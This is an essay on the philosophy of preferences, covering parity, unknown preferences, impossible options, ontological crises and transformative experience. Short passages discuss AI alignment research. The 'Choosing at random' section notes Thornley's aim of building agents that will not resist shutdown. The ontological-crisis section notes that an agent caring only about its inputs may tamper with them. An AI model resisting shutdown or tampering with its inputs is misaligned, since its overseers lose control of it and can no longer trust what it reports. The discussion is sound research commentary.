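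Broome argues for the second possibility from what he calls the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose it is false throughout the zone that law is better and false that music is better. We would expect the zone's upper edge to be blurred, with a salary at which it is false that music is better and neither true nor false that law is better. But the collapsing principle rules this out, because it implies that law is better at that salary. At the edge, one more pound would therefore change the claim that law is better from false to true, and Broome finds it hard to believe that "better than" has such a sharp boundary.

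The collapsing principle is open to counterexamples. Two gardens are identical except that the second also contains a plant that is a borderline case of a tree. It is false that the first garden has more trees, and neither true nor false that the second does. The principle therefore implies that the second has more trees, even though nobody has settled whether the plant is one. The encyclopedia cites several published counterexamples and concludes that they make Broome's argument less convincing.

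Others defend the vagueness view because it is simpler. They see no reason to add incomparability if the vagueness of evaluative words, which everyone already accepts, is enough to explain the hard cases. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the narrower point that the test does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague comparatives.

Ruth's baskets show how similar a preference gap is to a vague preference. One of her two weightings puts the first basket ahead, and the other puts the second ahead. If she has a gap, it is false that she prefers either basket. If "Ruth prefers" is vague, each weighting is an acceptable way of making it precise, and each gives a complete ranking. On the most common theory of vagueness, it is then true that she prefers the first basket, prefers the second or is indifferent, because this is true under both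 weightings. But none of the three options is true on its own. The arithmetic is the same on both views, so a list of her comparisons couldn't show which is correct.

Ruth Chang accepts that the small improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she gives a separate reason to think that hard cases are not cases of vagueness. If people disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can simply decide to count him as bald, and nothing substantive is left to settle. But if the student's friends decided to count leaving as "better", he would still face the question of how the two options compared. A critic might say that this question remains open because one of the usual three relations holds and nobody knows which. Chang replies that this objection assumes there is no fourth relation, which is the very point in dispute.

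### A fourth relation

In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) accepts the test up to the conclusion that none of the usual three relations holds. She denies that this makes the items incomparable, because they may be on a par, which she counts as a way of being comparable.

To show that such items really are comparable, Chang considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and music and sculpture are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang assumes that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable items incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the next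 sculptor up the series, and the next, and eventually with Michelangelo.

But reasoning in small steps would also prove that one grain of sand is a heap. If removing a grain from a heap always leaves a heap, you can keep removing grains until only one is left, and it will still count as a heap. Chang defended her argument against this comparison, but Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, describes another way it could be the same kind of argument, which her defence does not cover. He thinks this would also explain why her premise seems so plausible. *Parity and Comparability* objects to the same part of her case. If the objections succeed, we could still call Mozart and Michelangelo on a par, but Chang's argument would not show that they must be comparable.

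Parity is primarily a relation between values, and the value of the flats does not settle what Ines prefers. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, one thing is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if rationality permits people to prefer either. On this account, the flats might be on a par even though Ines firmly prefers the one with the garden and her neighbour, just as rationally, prefers the other.

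Chang extends the idea to attitudes, and holds that a person can have an attitude to two options other than preferring one, preferring the other or being indifferent. Someone who regards two careers as on a par neither strictly prefers one nor is indifferent, so she has a preferential gap. But she has finished comparing them and reached a verdict, and it would be a mistake for her to keep looking for a better verdict. Someone who cannot compare the careers at all would give the same answers to the small improvement test, and so, as things stand, would someone with an unknown preference between them.

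### How people fail to know what they want

If the test cannot tell an unknown preference from a gap, it matters whether people have unknown preferences and how they come to know them. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a mother, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She is startled and wonders whether she wants a second child. Over the following weeks, she notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn when she puts away his old clothes, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant.

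Katherine then tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether it still seems true when she reflects on it. It may not. She may realise that the baby she has been imagining is always the son she already has, in which case a better explanation is that she wants to have him all over again.

For Lawlor, this is an inference from effects to causes. Katherine asks why she keeps thinking about babies, rather than what it would be reasonable for someone in her position to want, and concludes that a desire is causing the thoughts. Because her conclusion can be wrong, it is an achievement when it is right. On this account, someone can fail to know what she wants because she hasn't paid attention to the right thoughts or has misjudged what caused them.

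Several philosophers have denied that people ordinarily learn their desires in this way. Charles Taylor held that how people interpret their feelings partly determines what those feelings are, though he did not think people could change them at will by relabelling them. Sydney Shoemaker held that a rational person who has a desire and understands the concept of desire knows about it without having to search. If she is asked "Shall I give you X?" and she wants it, she will say yes, other things being equal. Lawlor replies that if someone could explicitly offer Katherine another child, she would not know what to say and would have to attend to what the offer made her imagine and feel.

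Of the rival views, Richard Moran's bears most directly on Ines. He holds that a rational person ordinarily answers the question of whether she wants something by considering whether it is worth wanting. In making up her mind, she comes to know it. On this view, not knowing what she wants means not having made up her mind. Moran allows that a person may have a desire she cannot avow and may learn of it from her therapist, but he thinks she would relate to it almost as if it were someone else's.

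If Moran is right, a person who sincerely says "I don't know which flat I prefer" is usually reporting that she has not yet decided, and she has no hidden preference to discover. Lawlor objects that Moran confuses the question of what to want with the question of what one wants. A woman could set aside money, her career and her husband's opinion and still ask whether she wanted another child. She could also conclude that she wanted one but that having one would be a bad idea. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's model can apply to desire only if people already have some other way of knowing their desires. For example, someone could hardly decide whether a garden was worth a long journey to work without some idea of how much she wanted one.

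The two accounts may be right about different cases. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, considers a hungry diner who finds everything on the menu appealing and takes a closer look to see what she wants. She has put cost and nutrition aside, so she has little to deliberate about. She might still choose badly and regret it, which suggests that she can be wrong about what she wants, and so can also know it. It is harder to believe that Sartre's student could find his answer the same way, by taking a closer look at his options.

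Lawlor's account is also about desires, whereas a preference is a comparison between options. Ines can learn from some daydreams that she wants a garden, and from others that she wants to live above the market, without learning which she wants more. Lawlor notes that when people admit to being ambivalent, others soon ask them, and they soon ask themselves, "Well, which do you want more?" The question presupposes that there is an answer, and the pressure to give one might produce an answer where there was none.

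### Evidence of discovery and evidence of formation

Suppose Ines ends her search convinced that she prefers the river flat. She may have discovered a preference or formed one, and her conviction would feel much the same either way. Lawlor gives two typical signs that a person has identified a desire correctly: the desire explains what has been going through the person's mind, and acknowledging it changes their thoughts. Katherine, for example, begins to feel hope and anticipation, and her question becomes "how might we?". Lawlor does not regard these signs as proof. Some people will settle for any answer that ends the uncertainty, and trying on a desire for a while is one way people find out what they want.

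The first sign is more useful for telling whether someone discovered a preference or formed a new one, because it concerns what happened before the search ended. A newly formed desire would also bring hope and plans, but it could not have caused last month's daydreams.

The best evidence would date from before Ines started looking. Her friend could write down and seal a prediction based only on how she talks about the flats. Suppose such predictions are right 80% of the time when a preference already exists, and 50% of the time when a person forms one during the search for reasons that did not show in her earlier talk. One correct prediction then favours the view that the preference already existed by only 1.6 to one (0.8/0.5). Five correct predictions about five separate choices favour it by about ten to one, since (0.8/0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5.

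These figures are invented, and the second is too favorable to the friend's method. Whatever made Ines talk warmly about gardens might also have led her to form a preference for one later. The friend would then be right most of the time even if she had no preference when he wrote his prediction. On a dispositional account this hardly matters, because a stable tendency to end up choosing the garden is already close to a preference. On an account like Hausman's, she had no preference until she made the overall judgment, however predictable that judgment was.

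Another kind of evidence is whether a person's final preference depends on how they searched. If Ines would have preferred the river flat whichever flat she visited first and whoever went with her, an existing preference would explain it. If she would have preferred whichever flat she saw last, the search created the preference. Nobody can rerun her search in a different order, but a researcher could vary the order across many people, or across many small choices by one person. Even if people reached the same preference regardless of order, that would not prove they had it before searching, since different searches can reliably lead a person to form the same new preference.

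People often infer their preferences from disappointment. Lawlor observes that someone may hear unexpected news, feel keenly disappointed, and realise only then that she had wanted the thing she has lost. If Ines is disappointed to hear that another tenant has taken the river flat, she may conclude that she had preferred it all along. But she wanted both flats, so losing the market flat might have disappointed her just as much. Her disappointment is evidence of a preference only if the two losses would have affected her differently, so she would have to imagine each as vividly as the other and compare her reactions.

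What people later conclude they wanted is sometimes poor evidence that they had a preference. If Katherine never settles whether she wants a second child and doesn't have one, Lawlor expects her eventually to feel pressed into saying something like "I wanted it, but not enough". She would be choosing a description that fits what she did. It might be true, but she would feel the same pressure to say it if she had never had a preference.

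### Choosing at random

A researcher who cannot look into an agent's mind might hope to detect a missing preference from its choices. *The shutdown problem*, by Elliott Thornley, defines preference as reliable choice. Thornley has defended the criterion that follows from this definition, that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other in the same circumstances. Thornley wants to create artificial agents with missing preferences so that they will not resist shutdown.

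One critic replied that Thompson sampling is also random but need not involve incomplete preferences. Thompson sampling is a method for learning which of several options pays best while choosing among them. Each time, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true. An agent that is 70% confident that the left-hand slot machine pays better will play it 70% of the time.

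An agent that is only uncertain which option is better can choose much as if it lacked a preference between them. Suppose an agent wants only to get more money. Machine A always pays the same sum, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be £1 or £4, and machine B always pays £2. Using Thompson sampling, the agent plays A half the time, even though A's expected payout is £2.50. A third machine, A⁺, pays ten pence more than A, so either £1.10 or £4.10. It still beats B on only one of the two hypotheses, so the agent also plays it half the time when the alternative is B. But the agent always chooses A⁺ over A, because A⁺ pays more on both hypotheses.

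An observer who ran the small improvement test on these choices would record a preference gap, because an indifferent agent would have taken A⁺ over B every time. But this agent ranks every sum of money, and it chooses at random because it does not know what A pays. After playing A once, it knows the payoff and makes the same choice every time. Ruth's gap would remain even with full information, because she already knows exactly what is in her baskets.

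Thornley replied to the critic that random choice is enough for a lack of preference in the sense that matters to him, and that, whatever one calls it, random choosing makes it easier to train the behaviour he wants. He is entitled to define the word this way. Before the agent has played A, it does not reliably choose either machine, so by his definition it has no preference between playing A and playing B, even though its preferences over what they might pay are complete. The definition is useful for predicting and shaping behaviour, but not for finding out whether an agent has anything to learn about its own preferences.

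Random choice is not necessary for a gap either. On Hausman's account, Ines could have one even if habit made her choices perfectly regular.

People could also do something like Thompson sampling with beliefs about themselves. Suppose Ines is 60% confident that she prefers the river flat, and when asked, she says "the river" about six times in ten. Her answers vary because she is unsure of a preference she already has. Learning more might make them consistent, as it does for the agent at the slot machines. But if she said "the river" every time after a month of visits, that would not show that she had preferred it a month earlier, because people's answers also become consistent when they make up their minds.

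## Preferences over options described in contradictory or empty terms

Ines had two real flats to compare, but a flat advertised as "on the floor above the top floor" cannot exist. No discount on its rent could therefore show whether she preferred it or was indifferent.

The description of an option can fail in at least three ways. It can make a category mistake, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing, as when Ines's friend asks whether she would rather the number two were blue or green. It can also hide a contradiction. Edith, a retired engineer, wants to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, in a finite number of steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. This sounds like an ordinary geometry exercise, but a proof Ferdinand von Lindemann published in 1882 implies that it is impossible. Finally, a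 description can be consistent but refer to something that doesn't exist, as when Martin lights candles to please a god who, let us suppose, is not real.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the usual view in the 1940s and 1950s was Gilbert Ryle's, that such sentences are meaningless. If so, the friend has not offered Ines any options, so she has no preference to be ignorant of. W. V. Quine dismissed this view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If "two is blue" is meaningful but could never be true, it is the same kind of case as Edith's goal.

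Reports of people's attitudes count against Ryle. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense, and if the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts, "her toothbrush is pregnant" must mean something too. By the same reasoning, "Jane would prefer the number two to be blue" makes sense, but that does not tell us what would satisfy her. If asked, she may describe a numeral painted on a nursery wall, which is a real option and probably what she had in mind.

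### Jeffrey's formula

Leonard Savage's version of decision theory requires agents to rank some impossible options. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and his agent must rank every such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of the outcome "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The agent must rank an act that produces this outcome if the weekend is cold. According to the entry, it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences over such acts, but Savage's theorem depends on these preferences.

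Richard Jeffrey's theory does without them. In it, agents rank propositions, such as "it rains on Saturday" or "I rent the river flat". The desirability of a proposition p is the average utility of the worlds in which p is true, weighted by how probable each world is given p:

Des(p) = Σ u(w) × P(w | p).

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition p depends on P(w | p) for each world w in which p is true. P(w | p) is P(w) divided by P(p), so if P(p) is zero, the division is zero by zero and p has no desirability. Jeffrey therefore leaves out of the ranking any proposition to which the agent gives probability zero, and completeness applies only to the rest. A person who knows that nobody can square the circle has no preferential gap between squaring it and winning a chess cup, because squaring it is not an option for her.

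Edith has not read Lindemann. She thinks that if she spends an evening trying to square the circle, she has a 2% chance of success. If she succeeds, she thinks there is a 75% chance that a journal will make her famous, which she values at 100, and a 25% chance that nobody will notice, which she values at 20. The desirability of squaring the circle is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. She values winning the chess cup at 60, an evening of failed geometry at 5, and an evening with a novel at 6. An evening spent trying to square the circle is worth 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.5 to her.

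| | Before she reads the proof | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring the circle | 80 | undefined |
| Winning the chess cup | 60 | 60 |
| An evening spent trying | 6.5 | 5 |
| An evening with a novel | 6 | 6 |

The 80 does not depend on the 2%. If Edith put her chances at one in a million, squaring the circle would still be worth 80, as long as she expected the same things to follow from it. When her credence reaches zero, squaring the circle drops out of her ranking instead of sinking to the bottom. She still has a preference about how to spend the evening, but it reverses.

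Edith's 2% credence is itself hard to represent. Philosophers often identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. No possible world contains a squared circle, so the set for Edith's proposition is empty, and the laws of probability give the empty set a probability of zero. To represent her 2%, the theorist has to spread her credence over things that need not be possible, such as the stories she cannot rule out.

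In her story, the editors check the construction, find no mistake and print her name. This could happen, since editors have passed bad proofs before. Her friend could ask how she would feel about a world in which everyone, including her, wrongly believed that she had squared the circle. If she says it would be just as good, the 80 measures how much she wants acclaim, and she has misdescribed what she wants. If the idea appals her, part of the 80 depends on the construction being correct, which is impossible.

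Edith might also accept a substitute. Greek geometers could square the circle using a spiral that Archimedes described, which nobody can draw with a compass and straightedge alone. If she would have been happy with that from the start, she already had a preference for something possible and did not know it. But she may never have thought about which tools count, and if she decides today that the spiral will do, she has formed a new preference.

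So the 80 helps to predict Edith's evenings, but it is a poor guide to giving her what she prefers.

Martin's case is easier to model, because on most views a god could have existed. His 90% confidence that a god exists is a probability over possible worlds, and "the god is pleased" has an ordinary desirability. Jeffrey's formula fails only if he becomes certain that there is no god. He could then still say that he would prefer a world with a kind god to one with a cruel god, but the formula would give neither a value. Some theories of probability fix this by treating conditional probability as basic, so that P(w | p) can exist even when P(p) is zero. This doesn't help with the squared circle, because in the standard versions every proposition has a probability of one given a contradiction, so the weights no longer add up to one and there is no average to take.

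### Whether anyone can prefer the impossible

David Hume held that nobody can even conceive of the impossible. If he was right, Edith must be thinking of something else when she thinks of squaring the circle, and that is what she prefers. Others accept that she can think of it but deny that she desires it. The blog post *On Desire 2018 Part 20* (2018) discusses a paper by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker that distinguishes desires from wishes, which concern things that nobody can change by acting. On this view, Edith wishes that she could square the circle but does not desire it.

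This distinction between wishes and desires is less convincing because Edith works on the problem. She buys paper and gives up her evenings, just as she would if it had a solution. If what matters is whether she believes she can succeed, she has a desire. If success must actually be possible, she has been wishing without knowing it, and the distinction doesn't affect anything she thinks or does.

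People also have preferences about many things they know they cannot affect. In *It's not absurd to desire the impossible* (2009), Holbo argues that wishing is a form of wanting, though he concedes that how desire relates to belief, expectation and action is a delicate question. *Whimsical Desires* defends the view that a person can want something without being disposed to do anything, citing desires that no action could help to realise. Those who follow Hausman can accept this, but anyone who defines preferences as dispositions to choose will not.

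Unsolved problems in mathematics provide a better argument. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who has spent ten years trying to prove it would prefer it to be true. Either its truth or its falsehood is impossible, and nobody knows which. If no one could have a preference between two propositions when one of them was impossible, she would have no preference here, which is hard to believe. Jeffrey's formula handles her case well if she gives some credence to both the conjecture and its negation.

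Restricting what people can want is also hard to justify as a way to avoid paradox. *Paradoxical Desires* (2019) constructs a combination of desires that leads to a paradox. One could respond by denying that anyone could have this combination, but the paper argues that no reasonable view of mental content gives a reason to deny it, and favors revising classical logic instead.

If people can prefer impossible things, a preference cannot simply be a ranking of sets of possible worlds. There is no largest prime number and the circle cannot be squared, so "I find the largest prime" and "I square the circle" are both true in no possible world. Treated as sets of worlds, they are the same proposition, so the ranking cannot represent the fact that Edith wants to do one and has no interest in the other.

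Several logicians have therefore let attitudes depend on how an option is described. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, build a logic in which an agent can intend one thing without intending everything logically equivalent to it. What she intends depends partly on the decision problem she takes herself to face. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) applies a similar idea to choice. Its agents choose between pieces of language, and each agent has a "theory", a set of statements that she takes to be true in every state. In one example, people choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer hear either that 90 patients in 100 live or that 10 in 100 die. An agent whose theory does not connect the two statements can reverse her ranking of the treatments when the description changes. Similarly, a theorist could describe Edith as having a theory that leaves out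 Lindemann's result, and include states in which she succeeds.

*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026) offers a more conservative explanation of framing, in which a person's ranking of possible worlds stays fixed. Her answers change because she changes how she uses that ranking to compare propositions, each of which covers many worlds. When a description emphasises deaths, for example, people may compare the best worlds that each proposition allows. This explanation cannot be extended to Edith, because a proposition that is true in no world has no best world to compare.

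Letting preferences depend on descriptions fits what people say and do, but it makes it ambiguous what a person prefers. A patient who favours surgery under one description and radiation under the other has not told her doctor which treatment she prefers. Once she sees that the descriptions are equivalent, she has to rank the treatments the same way under both, but her earlier answers may not determine which way. When Edith learns that her description fits nothing, she has even less basis for ranking her options.

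### When the model behind a goal changes

An agent that loses the concepts in which all its goals are stated is in more trouble than Edith, who loses one goal and can take up chess. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* defines the term as what an agent goes through when its model of reality, its "ontology", changes. For instance, if Martin loses his faith, his goals may become obsolete or even nonsensical, and he has to reconstruct his preferences to fit his new view of the world.

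The problem is sharpest for artificial agents whose programmers have defined a goal in terms of a particular model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change when its theories do. But they care about the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may learn to tamper with them.

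The alternative that he explores is to translate the goal. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility for each state of O₀. The method looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The agent then values a new state at the average utility of the old states that it corresponds to:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state).

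The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. A good map lets us use either model in place of the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give the same predictions about what the agent will observe. The method measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A search program then adjusts φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, to minimize the total.

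His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was:

| | New square 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
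| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives old square 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0. The translated goal does the same for new square 5, so the agent should still go to the right end. This is the intuitive answer, though de Blanc grants that the agent might, less plausibly, stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought.

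Suppose instead that the programmers had wanted the agent on old square 3, which is both one step from the right end of the four-square corridor and two steps from the left end. In a corridor of five squares, the first description fits new square 4 and the second fits new square 3. The same map gives new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent goes to square 4. This result comes from the map, because nothing in the old goal favoured square 4. The programmers may have had a preference between the two descriptions, but they never wrote it down, and the map does not depend on it.

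The translation also loses information. With the published figures, translating the middle square (new square 3) into the old model and back gives square 3 only 27.6% of the time. The old model has no middle square, so the agent can value it only as a blend of its neighbours, even if the programmers would have had strong views about it.

A more serious objection is that the method would also translate Martin's goal. It maps every new state to some mixture of old ones, so every new state gets a utility. In Martin's old model, the god was pleased when candles were lit. If the two models make the same predictions about candles and about what he will see, the method will match godless worlds full of lit candles with old worlds in which the god was pleased. Martin would then go on lighting candles. He might do so anyway, for comfort, but it would be odd to say he had wanted this all along.

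Defining translation so that it can fail avoids this result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function that assigns numerical features to things. A linear translation exists only if a linear function recovers one set of features exactly from the other. If Ruth's old model recorded only the total number of fruits in a basket and her new one records apples and oranges separately, she can recover the old total by adding the two counts, so a goal stated as a total carries over without guesswork. No linear function recovers the separate counts from the total.

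De Blanc presented his method as a starting point. It covers only models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones. He also thought it worth studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Concepts that come apart

People seem to do this by extending old concepts to new cases. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI call the process concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that most concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start another. A police robot using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. The paper uses the term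 "model splintering" for cases where such features stop occurring together, and defines concept extrapolation as extending a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The corridor goal splintered in the same way when "one step from the right" and "two steps from the left" stopped referring to the same square.

The company tested the idea on CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that learns to go right does as well as one that learns to get the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in their paper *CoinRun*, then put the coin in random places. An agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly by bumping into it on its way. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%.

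Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their algorithm used what the agent saw to produce two candidate goals that both fitted the training data, roughly "go right" and "get the coin". An agent that pursued the average of the two goals got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For a second agent, a person looked at one picture of success under each goal and chose the coin. After further training, that agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the results come from the company's own tests in a single game.

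The person's choice matters most for the question of missing preferences. The training data did not determine which goal was right, but the person knew that the point was to get the coin and conveyed that existing preference with one answer. If the researchers had instead shown Ruth two baskets of fruit, she would have had no preference to report, but the agent would still have received one bit of information from her choice.

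Armstrong does not claim that there is always an answer to find. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he says that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. For example, the everyday notion of temperature led both to the physicist's definition and to the study of how hot and cold feel. He sees no "true essence of human value" for an extrapolation to reach. He thinks that "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, but he also says that if people discarded the idea of legal equality and rebuilt it from the same feelings about fairness, they might end up with something quite different.

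When several successors remain, he suggests combining them cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one successor scores two policies at 5 and 8, and another scores them at 5 and 2. The logarithms add up to log 25 for the first policy and log 16 for the second, so the first wins. Adding the plain scores would produce a tie. The successors disagree about which policy is better, so the preference for the first comes from the method of combining scores rather than from the old goal, though it may be a sensible compromise.

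Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raises a harder case. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that he always wants it high. Another is that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two extrapolations have nothing in common to compromise on. Armstrong replies that one should ignore the reversal unless something in the person's earlier preferences or behaviour points to it. This rule works well for excluding absurd candidates, and it leaves one answer in the bank case, but it does not help when the evidence supports several reasonable candidates equally well.

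Ruth's set of utility functions offers a way to tell whether a method discovers a preference or creates one. We can treat each reasonable successor of the old goal as one function in the set. If all the functions rank A above B, the old goal already implied that ranking, and a good method finds it. Any method that returns an answer when the functions disagree has added something to the old goal. A doctor in 1850 who wanted to prevent deaths had never thought of heart transplants, but if told that the patient would walk out of the hospital, he would surely have agreed that the surgeon had not killed anyone. He might have had no answer about a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working while a machine keeps the heart beating. Families and lawmakers who knew all the facts have still disagreed about such patients.

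## Preferences over options the agent has not experienced or thought of

A time traveller could have explained heart transplants to the doctor of 1850 well enough for him to judge them. If Ines had never eaten Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, explanations would help her less. She could learn its ingredients and read other people's opinions of it and still not know how it would taste to her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having that kind of experience. Her examples include trying new foods, going to war and having a first child. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices both rationally and in the way they want to make them. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, divides the argument into nine steps:

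1. Some decisions are choices between outcomes that involve having experiences.
2. Some of those experiences are epistemically transformative.
3. An act is rational only if the agent's preferences over its possible outcomes are rational.
4. Those preferences are rational only if she bases them on information about the outcomes.
5. The standard way to do this is to imagine each outcome, and nobody can form an informed preference about a transformative experience in that way.
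6. So the preferences she forms about such experiences by imagining them are not rational.
7. So she cannot choose rationally in these cases if she relies on imagination.
8. If she relies on something else, such as other people's reports, her preferences can be rational, but they will not be authentic, and they will alienate her from her own choice.
9. So in these cases she cannot act both rationally and authentically.

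Having a child may also change what a person wants, making it what Paul calls a personally transformative experience. A woman might value her friends' company more than a child's and know that having a child will reverse this ranking. She knows both rankings, so her difficulty is deciding which should guide her.

### Spreading credence over possible utilities

Pettigrew, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, argues that new experiences such as eating Vegemite pose no special problem for decision theory. He starts with a room where a visitor, say Ines, will either gain or lose £5. She doesn't know how much entering the room is worth to her, but she knows how much each outcome is worth, so she can average those values, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. The same method works for Vegemite if she knows that it tastes like something she has eaten before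 but doesn't know which thing. But if the taste may be entirely new, she cannot list the possibilities, let alone say how much she would like each one.

Pettigrew's solution is to leave out the tastes and assign probabilities directly to the utilities. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ u × P(my utility for A is u).

Suppose that not eating Vegemite is worth 0 to Ines, and that she thinks her utility for eating it is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. With no other evidence, she might give each value a probability of one in five. Her expected utility for eating it is then −18, so she should not eat it.

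Those equal probabilities are hard to justify. Pettigrew points out that, for all Ines knows, one possible taste would be worth −100 to her and fifteen would be worth −50. If there were one taste for each of the other numbers, and she gave every taste the same probability, the average would be about −42. If the fifteen tastes were worth 30 instead, the average would be about 17, and she should try some. Pettigrew replies that this problem arises whenever someone has very little evidence, such as when guessing the colour of a handkerchief in another person's pocket. He is right that the problem is old, but Ines's choice can still depend on how she happens to divide up the possibilities.

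Ines will usually have some evidence, because she can watch her friends eat Vegemite and ask them about it. Reports about parenthood are less reliable, since parents are under pressure to say they are glad to have children. Pettigrew notes that Ines can use Bayes' theorem to allow for this. Suppose 95% of parents who are glad say they are, and 60% of those who are not glad also say they are. If Ines was 50% confident that a friend was glad, hearing him say so should raise her confidence to only 61%. She must also decide which parents are similar enough to her to be a guide. Doctors face the same difficulty when they use the results of a drug trial to treat a particular patient.

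Paul replied to the post with a dilemma. If Ines needs only probabilities over numbers, her inability to imagine parenthood leaves her with such a wide range of numbers to consider that deciding to have a child becomes like rolling a many-sided die. If she has to understand what the numbers stand for in her own life, she cannot do so until she has the child. Pettigrew accepts the first alternative, and thinks decision theory's ability to compare very different outcomes on one scale is a strength. Paul agrees that decision theorists can respond in this way, but she objects that this is an unacceptable way to make a decision that will reshape someone's life.

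### How much experience a preference needs

Friedman questions Paul's premises, particularly steps 4, 5 and 8. She has some sympathy for step 4. If an ice-cream maker launched two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander and kept the ingredients secret, something would be wrong with preferring one to the other. But decision theorists mostly require only that an agent's preferences fit together, wherever they came from. If a woman strongly prefers having a child, then, other things being equal, standard decision theory recommends having one. Friedman therefore blames Paul's additional requirements, rather than decision theory, for the conclusion that people cannot make such choices well.

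Against step 5, Friedman argues that people lack only the exact feel of a new experience. They may know a good deal about what it will be like, what they would have to give up for it, and whether they think it right. She takes Paul to accept that someone who has never been in a shark's jaws can rationally prefer to stay out of them. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that this person would find being mauled ecstatic, and Friedman asks why similar doubts should matter so much for parenthood. As for step 8, she can't see what is inauthentic about acting on a deeply held desire for a child, whether or not the person formed it by imagining parenthood.

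The shark example shows that people can have preferences about things they have never experienced. Ines's dislike of pain and injury is enough to give her a preference in that case, but her tastes in food may not determine whether she prefers toast with or without Vegemite. Friedman adds that decision theory gives no guidance when an agent has no determinate preferences, so it matters whether Pettigrew's method reveals a preference or only works around the lack of one.

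### Whether there is a utility to be uncertain about

Pettigrew's formula uses statements such as "My utility for eating Vegemite is 10". Ines's probabilities for these statements must add up to one, so she has to be certain that one of them is true. If she has no preferences about Vegemite yet, it is unclear what could make any of them true.

Greg, a commenter on the post, raised a version of this problem. He wrote that traditional decision theorists treat utilities as just a numerical representation of an agent's preferences, so the agent cannot consult them to find out what she prefers. Pettigrew answered that the debate assumes a kind of realism on which utilities are more than that and an agent can use them to set her preferences. Paul, who is also a realist, conceded that an agent who has not had the experience may lack the concepts she needs to form the preference. There would then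 be no preference for the axioms of decision theory to apply to. Paul suggested that completeness could fail in this "new way" even though an ideally informed judge could compare the options.

Ines can avoid assuming that she already has a utility for eating Vegemite by treating the statements as predictions. "My utility for eating Vegemite is 10" would then mean that if she ate some, she would value the experience at 10. To choose, she needs only this prediction and a general preference for eating things she will like. This is a sensible way to decide whether to try Vegemite, but it does not show that she already has a preference about it, because her friend could make the same kind of prediction about a newborn baby, who has no such preference.

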